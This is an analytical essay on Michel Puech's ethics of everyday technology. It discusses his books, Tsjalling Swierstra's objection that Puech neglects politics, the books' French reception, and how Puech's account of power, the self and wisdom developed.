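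Swierstra's comment on the article appeared online on 17 October 2015 and in print in June 2017. He was responding to the article, not to *Homo sapiens technologicus*, so his objections apply to the book only where it makes the same claims. He was a sympathetic reader who had been an activist in non-violent resistance. He connects Puech with a change he welcomes in the study of society, from theories of struggle and competition towards an interest in trust, empathy and care.

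Swierstra asks four questions: what the problem is, what counts as confrontation, what non-confrontation is supposed to solve, and how the art of living relates to political and ethical assessment. These questions lead to his suspicion about class and his complaint that the proposed solution does not fit the diagnosed problem.

Swierstra observes that Puech conflates confrontation with disruption of the self. When Swierstra travels to disrupt his routines, he confronts nobody, and he sometimes chooses debate over dialogue precisely to keep his convictions from being disrupted. People can therefore oppose others without being disrupted themselves, so Puech needs a separate argument to show that opposition harms those who engage in it.

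Whether Puech wants existential awareness to complement critique and ethical evaluation or to replace them matters most for politics. If it complements them, he has to explain how a non-confrontational attitude fits with confrontational methods. If it replaces them, people lose those methods. Swierstra thinks Puech leans towards replacement, because Puech adopts the slogan "Don't confront the system, but bypass it". *Ordinary Technoethics* supports this reading by calling for a shift from the political to the ethical.

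Delvenne and Parotte (2018), in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, take nearly the opposite view of technology assessment, though they are not writing about Puech. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open conflict between adversaries who accept each other's legitimacy. They argue that technology assessment is itself politics and that assessors should make their political identities explicit. They seem right, at least about the choice of what to assess. Someone who studies how a delivery app affects its customers' patience but ignores the drivers' wages has already favoured the customers' concerns.

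Swierstra's main example is climate change, which he says people won't solve by growing their own vegetables. He thinks such activities tempt people because they are on a human scale and bring instant gratification, whereas large problems need large solutions. The vegetable example is a little unfair to Puech, who also writes about driving, heating and air conditioning, which use far more energy than a vegetable garden could save. But Swierstra's main point also holds for these better examples, since a household can use less electricity but can't decide whether the power station burns coal.

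Puech published a reply to Swierstra in the same journal. Puech's 2010 account of local groups that recruit institutions already offers some common ground, because Swierstra wants people's everyday tinkering with technology to inform ethical assessment and political decisions. Both would start from what people do with their devices. They disagree about whether people can bypass a system that obstructs them or must sometimes confront it.

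### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about facts. If people who take up microactions become more willing to support laws with the same aim, Puech is right that personal change can prepare the way for collective change. If they feel that they have done their share and lose interest in the laws, Swierstra's worry about substitution is justified. Researchers could test this by following the same people for several years, preferably including some with little money and few choices.

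History can also show how far personal choices go before they need political help. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in many spray cans could damage the ozone layer. As Puech would hope, many Americans stopped buying the cans before their government banned most of them in 1978. But refrigerators and air conditioners used the same family of gases, and few people could choose a model without them. Those uses declined after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it. This case suits a theory in which personal choices start a change and politics completes it. To show that politics is obsolete, Puech would need cases of similar size in which personal choices also completed the change.

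## French reception and the way to the English book

*Homo sapiens technologicus* is in French, but the critics who objected to Puech's view of politics wrote in English. Although Nonfiction has a profile of Puech, French reviews of the book and interviews about it are hard to find. The book may still have received attention in France, since many reviews and broadcasts from 2008 never reached an open archive.

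### The book in French philosophy

Vial's 2012 thesis on the digital revolution lists 135 works in its bibliography, none of them by Puech, though it would have been a natural place to discuss his book. Vial presents the thesis as philosophy of technology and attacks what he calls "misotechnique" ideology, a hatred of technique, with Ellul as a main target. Puech has the same opponents, but the two writers' subjects differ enough to explain the omission. Puech asks how to live well with devices, while Vial asks how devices change what people perceive and accept as real. Vial takes his idea of a "technical system" from the historian Bertrand Gille, who described how the techniques of a period come to depend on one another.

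Six years later, Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018) gave Puech a chapter of his own in *French Philosophy of Technology*. In their introduction, they mention him among the French authors who ask what a flourishing life in a technological environment could be, rather than trying to predict the consequences of new research. They quote his 2016 English book but don't cite the 2008 book, which is sensible in a volume for readers abroad.

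Goffi's chapter in the same collection surveys the ethics of technology in France and cites nothing by Puech. Goffi knew Puech's work, however, because he and another French colleague, Cérézuelle, who wants to slow technical change down, discussed a draft of Puech's chapter at an authors' workshop in Paris in June 2015. In his acknowledgement, Puech mentions the discussion but not what they said.

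### Starting from daily use

Puech was already writing in English when the symposium appeared. In *Ordinary Technoethics* (2013), he attacks the way universities organise ethics as a pyramid with three levels. At the top is metaethics, the study of how ethics is possible. Normative ethics formulates rules and values, and applied ethics derives from these the rules for a particular field, such as medicine, engineering or war.

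Puech objects to the word "applied" because deriving a rule for telephones from a general principle does not by itself change how anyone behaves. Drawing on his experience of universities and consulting, he says that such work has no effect in practice. That is too sweeping, since ethicists and lawyers worked out the doctrine of informed consent on paper, and surgeons now explain an operation before they perform it.

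The alternative Puech proposes takes its name from a dispute in the philosophy of language. In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers wanted to build an ideal language for science, while others, led by J. L. Austin, studied how people actually talk, including the excuses they make. Puech wants philosophers to pay the same attention to how people use devices. He has little patience with the masters of Austin's school, who kept refining their descriptions without reaching a conclusion anyone could use. In his account, the method became fruitful when it was combined with American pragmatism, John Dewey's tradition of judging ideas by their practical results.

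Puech derives "ethics" from the Greek word for habit instead of the similar word for character, so he treats a value as something people do. One of his examples is writing an email. The writer must choose whether a call or a letter would be better, which address to use, when to send the message, how long to make it and how to sign it. Each choice can show consideration for the recipient or a lack of it, and hardly anyone learned to make these choices from a moral lecture. Another example is talking with someone who is wearing earphones. Taking them out is a courtesy, and so is talking without resentment to a person who leaves them in.

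Extending his comparison with a mother tongue, Puech imagines "ethical natives", who would act well as easily as native speakers talk. But a group can be wrong about how to treat people, whereas native speakers as a group can hardly be wrong about their own grammar, because their usage makes the grammar. Ethics can therefore start with daily use but can't rely on it alone. If everyone in an office answers messages at midnight, they are all fluent in the custom, and a colleague with small children who calls it unfair must appeal to something beyond it. Puech does the same when he objects to overheated flats on the grounds that the exploitation of natural resources ends in the oppression of people somewhere, which nobody learns just from heating a flat.

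Puech was less alone in this project than his tone suggests. In the collection by Loeve and colleagues, Goffi reports that French philosophers of technology would almost unanimously deny being specialists in applied ethics. Christelle Didier, for instance, studied the values engineers hold in practice rather than trying to write them a decision-making guide. Bensaude Vincent and Nurock proposed a "fieldwork ethics" for nanotechnology that attends to how its objects come into being. They also called for democratic debate about nanotechnology, which shows that philosophers can start from practice without expecting politics to disappear.

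### *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology*

Puech (2016) devotes a whole book, *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology*, to everyday devices. The first of its six chapters introduces technoethics, the ethics of technology. The second is about how nature, people and technology evolve together, and the third is about the moral importance of everyday devices. The next two cover the self, sustainability and small personal acts, and the last covers wisdom in daily life.

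Besides the two vacuum cleaners, the book's leading example is the fluidity of a smartphone interface. This fluidity could matter morally because one screen leads to the next without a pause, which leaves the user few moments to decide to stop. Unlike the Dyson's efficiency, which saves its owner time, the telephone's smoothness can use up an evening. Users who notice how pleasant the smoothness feels are better able to ask how it affects them.

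In his 2018 chapter, Puech praises text messaging, which engineers had added as a minor technical channel and users turned into a new way of talking. He considers this a model of wise use because users neither gave up the telephone nor kept to the use its makers had prescribed.

In the book, Puech most wants to reopen the question of power. He distinguishes technology, which is power over the outer world, from politics and domination, which are power over other people, and from ethics and wisdom, which are power over oneself. People try technology first, whatever the problem. In his 2018 chapter, Puech illustrates the distinction with smoking. Technology offers nicotine patches and electronic cigarettes, and politics offers bans, taxes and deterrent pictures on the packet. Smokers can also quit by changing themselves and their surroundings, but Puech objects that people treat this as a last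 resort and hardly mention it.

He has a point, since a patch does little for a smoker who has not decided to stop. But the example shows how much the kinds of power overlap. A smoker who is changing her surroundings will throw out the ashtrays and avoid smoky bars, and a law that bans smoking in bars helps her do this. She may even have voted for it for this reason. Puech's scheme has no good place for such a law because it puts politics and domination in one category. Hannah Arendt used "power" to mean what people can do when they act together. Without a similar concept, Puech can't properly describe a boycott or the Wikipedia volunteers he admires.

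Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher's page carries two promotional endorsements. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann writes that the philosophy of technology needs new life and that the book provides it. Puech relies on Borgmann's idea of "focal" activities, such as cooking a real meal, around which people gather, so Borgmann was praising a book close to his own work. Diane Michelfelder writes that the book shows how everyday acts can promote flourishing without complacency and without preventing resistance to technology "when appropriate". That would answer the charge of passivity, but she gives no argument for it there.

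### From the first book to the second

Puech lists *Homo sapiens technologicus* in the references of both *Ordinary Technoethics* and the 2018 chapter, but he does not call it the groundwork of the English book in either. The chapter refers readers to the 2008 book for its picture of the human being and to the 2016 book for the three kinds of power. This suggests a good deal of continuity, but not that he had a plan from the start.

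Puech shortens the name of the first book's human being to "Technosapiens", who still has to become wise to survive its own destructive power. He also gives nature a larger role. In the 2018 chapter, he begins with Simondon's distinction between a component such as a diode, a device such as a television set, and a system such as television broadcasting. He adds the technosphere as the next level up and places it inside the sphere of living things. He also writes "he/she" where the French book used masculine pronouns, and says the abundance that worries him reaches only 80 per cent of people in industrialised countries. This partly answers Swierstra's suspicion about class, though the diagnosis still leaves out a fifth of people in those countries and many people elsewhere.

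Puech's account of the self still includes the ancient exercises, but he now reads Foucault differently. A critic of the 2008 book had complained that he borrowed the exercises and forgot the struggles around them. The 2018 chapter draws on lectures by Foucault that were published in 2008, probably too late for Puech's own book. It describes a "resistive" self that uses the pressure of power as material for its own construction, much as an aikido fighter uses an attacker's force. This is a fairer use of Foucault, yet Puech still plays down his politics. He quotes Foucault's remark that philosophy is concerned with "the question of the subject in politics", as opposed to the question of politics, but this remark still places the subject within politics.

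The English book has a chapter on small acts, but none of its chapter titles mentions politics. Puech took the idea of an implicit collective from Schelling in 2008, but neither *Ordinary Technoethics* nor the 2018 chapter lists Schelling in its references. In the 2018 chapter, Puech relies on examples instead. Users left expensive encyclopedias for Wikipedia, and the Minitel, a centralised French network of home terminals, for the internet. These examples are better evidence than an empty staircase, because the small acts had a collective effect.

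But each user benefited immediately from Wikipedia because it was free and easy to search. Someone who gives up flying to protect the climate bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone. Puech remarks that people choose LibreOffice, a free set of office programs, partly because it outcompetes its rivals in the market. He does not ask what comparable advantage could lead people to protect the climate. His YouTube example is worse. He says its viewers bypass television and advertising corporations, but YouTube belongs to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

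Puech also borrows a remark by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that he voted for the electricity company's whole network each time he switched on his typewriter. For Puech, driving a car or eating a steak is a vote of the same kind. The comparison gives a small act some dignity, but shoppers don't have equal votes as they would in an election, because the rich can buy more.

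Puech adds the most new sources to his account of wisdom. *Ordinary Technoethics* already called for a wisdom within anyone's reach. Its models were the Confucian *junzi*, whom Puech describes as an ordinary performer of ethics, and Seneca's *proficiens*, who is still making progress toward wisdom. The 2016 book sets Asian traditions beside humanism and pragmatism. The 2018 chapter takes from Zen Buddhism an exercise called *samu*, meditation during ordinary work such as sweeping a courtyard, and Puech extends it to driving and shopping. Thoreau remains important because Puech finds the same advice in Thoreau's self-reliance as in the Zen idea of depending on one's own power.

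Puech calls the aim of all this harmony. A wise person perceives the harmony already present in a situation and acts, or refrains from acting, to increase it. Puech contrasts this with the Western industrial habit of planning a goal and imposing it by the most efficient means. Two of his examples, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, fit this contrast badly. He says they were moved by a vision of civil harmony that did not exist in their time, which sounds like a goal, and both men planned their campaigns carefully.

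Peter Hershock, an American philosopher who adapts Buddhist thought to modern technology, gives Puech a stronger argument. Hershock holds that the better people become at controlling their circumstances, the more their circumstances come to need control. An office tower with sealed windows, for instance, depends on its air conditioning in a way that an older building does not. If Hershock is right, better technology alone will not bring people to a point where they have enough, and they will have to learn when to stop. Meditation alone may not teach them this, since an attentive driver burns about as much petrol as a distracted one. To give the driver a reason to leave the car at home, Puech also needs the two values he named in *Ordinary Technoethics*: satiety, the ability to have enough, and frugality, which is caring about satiety.
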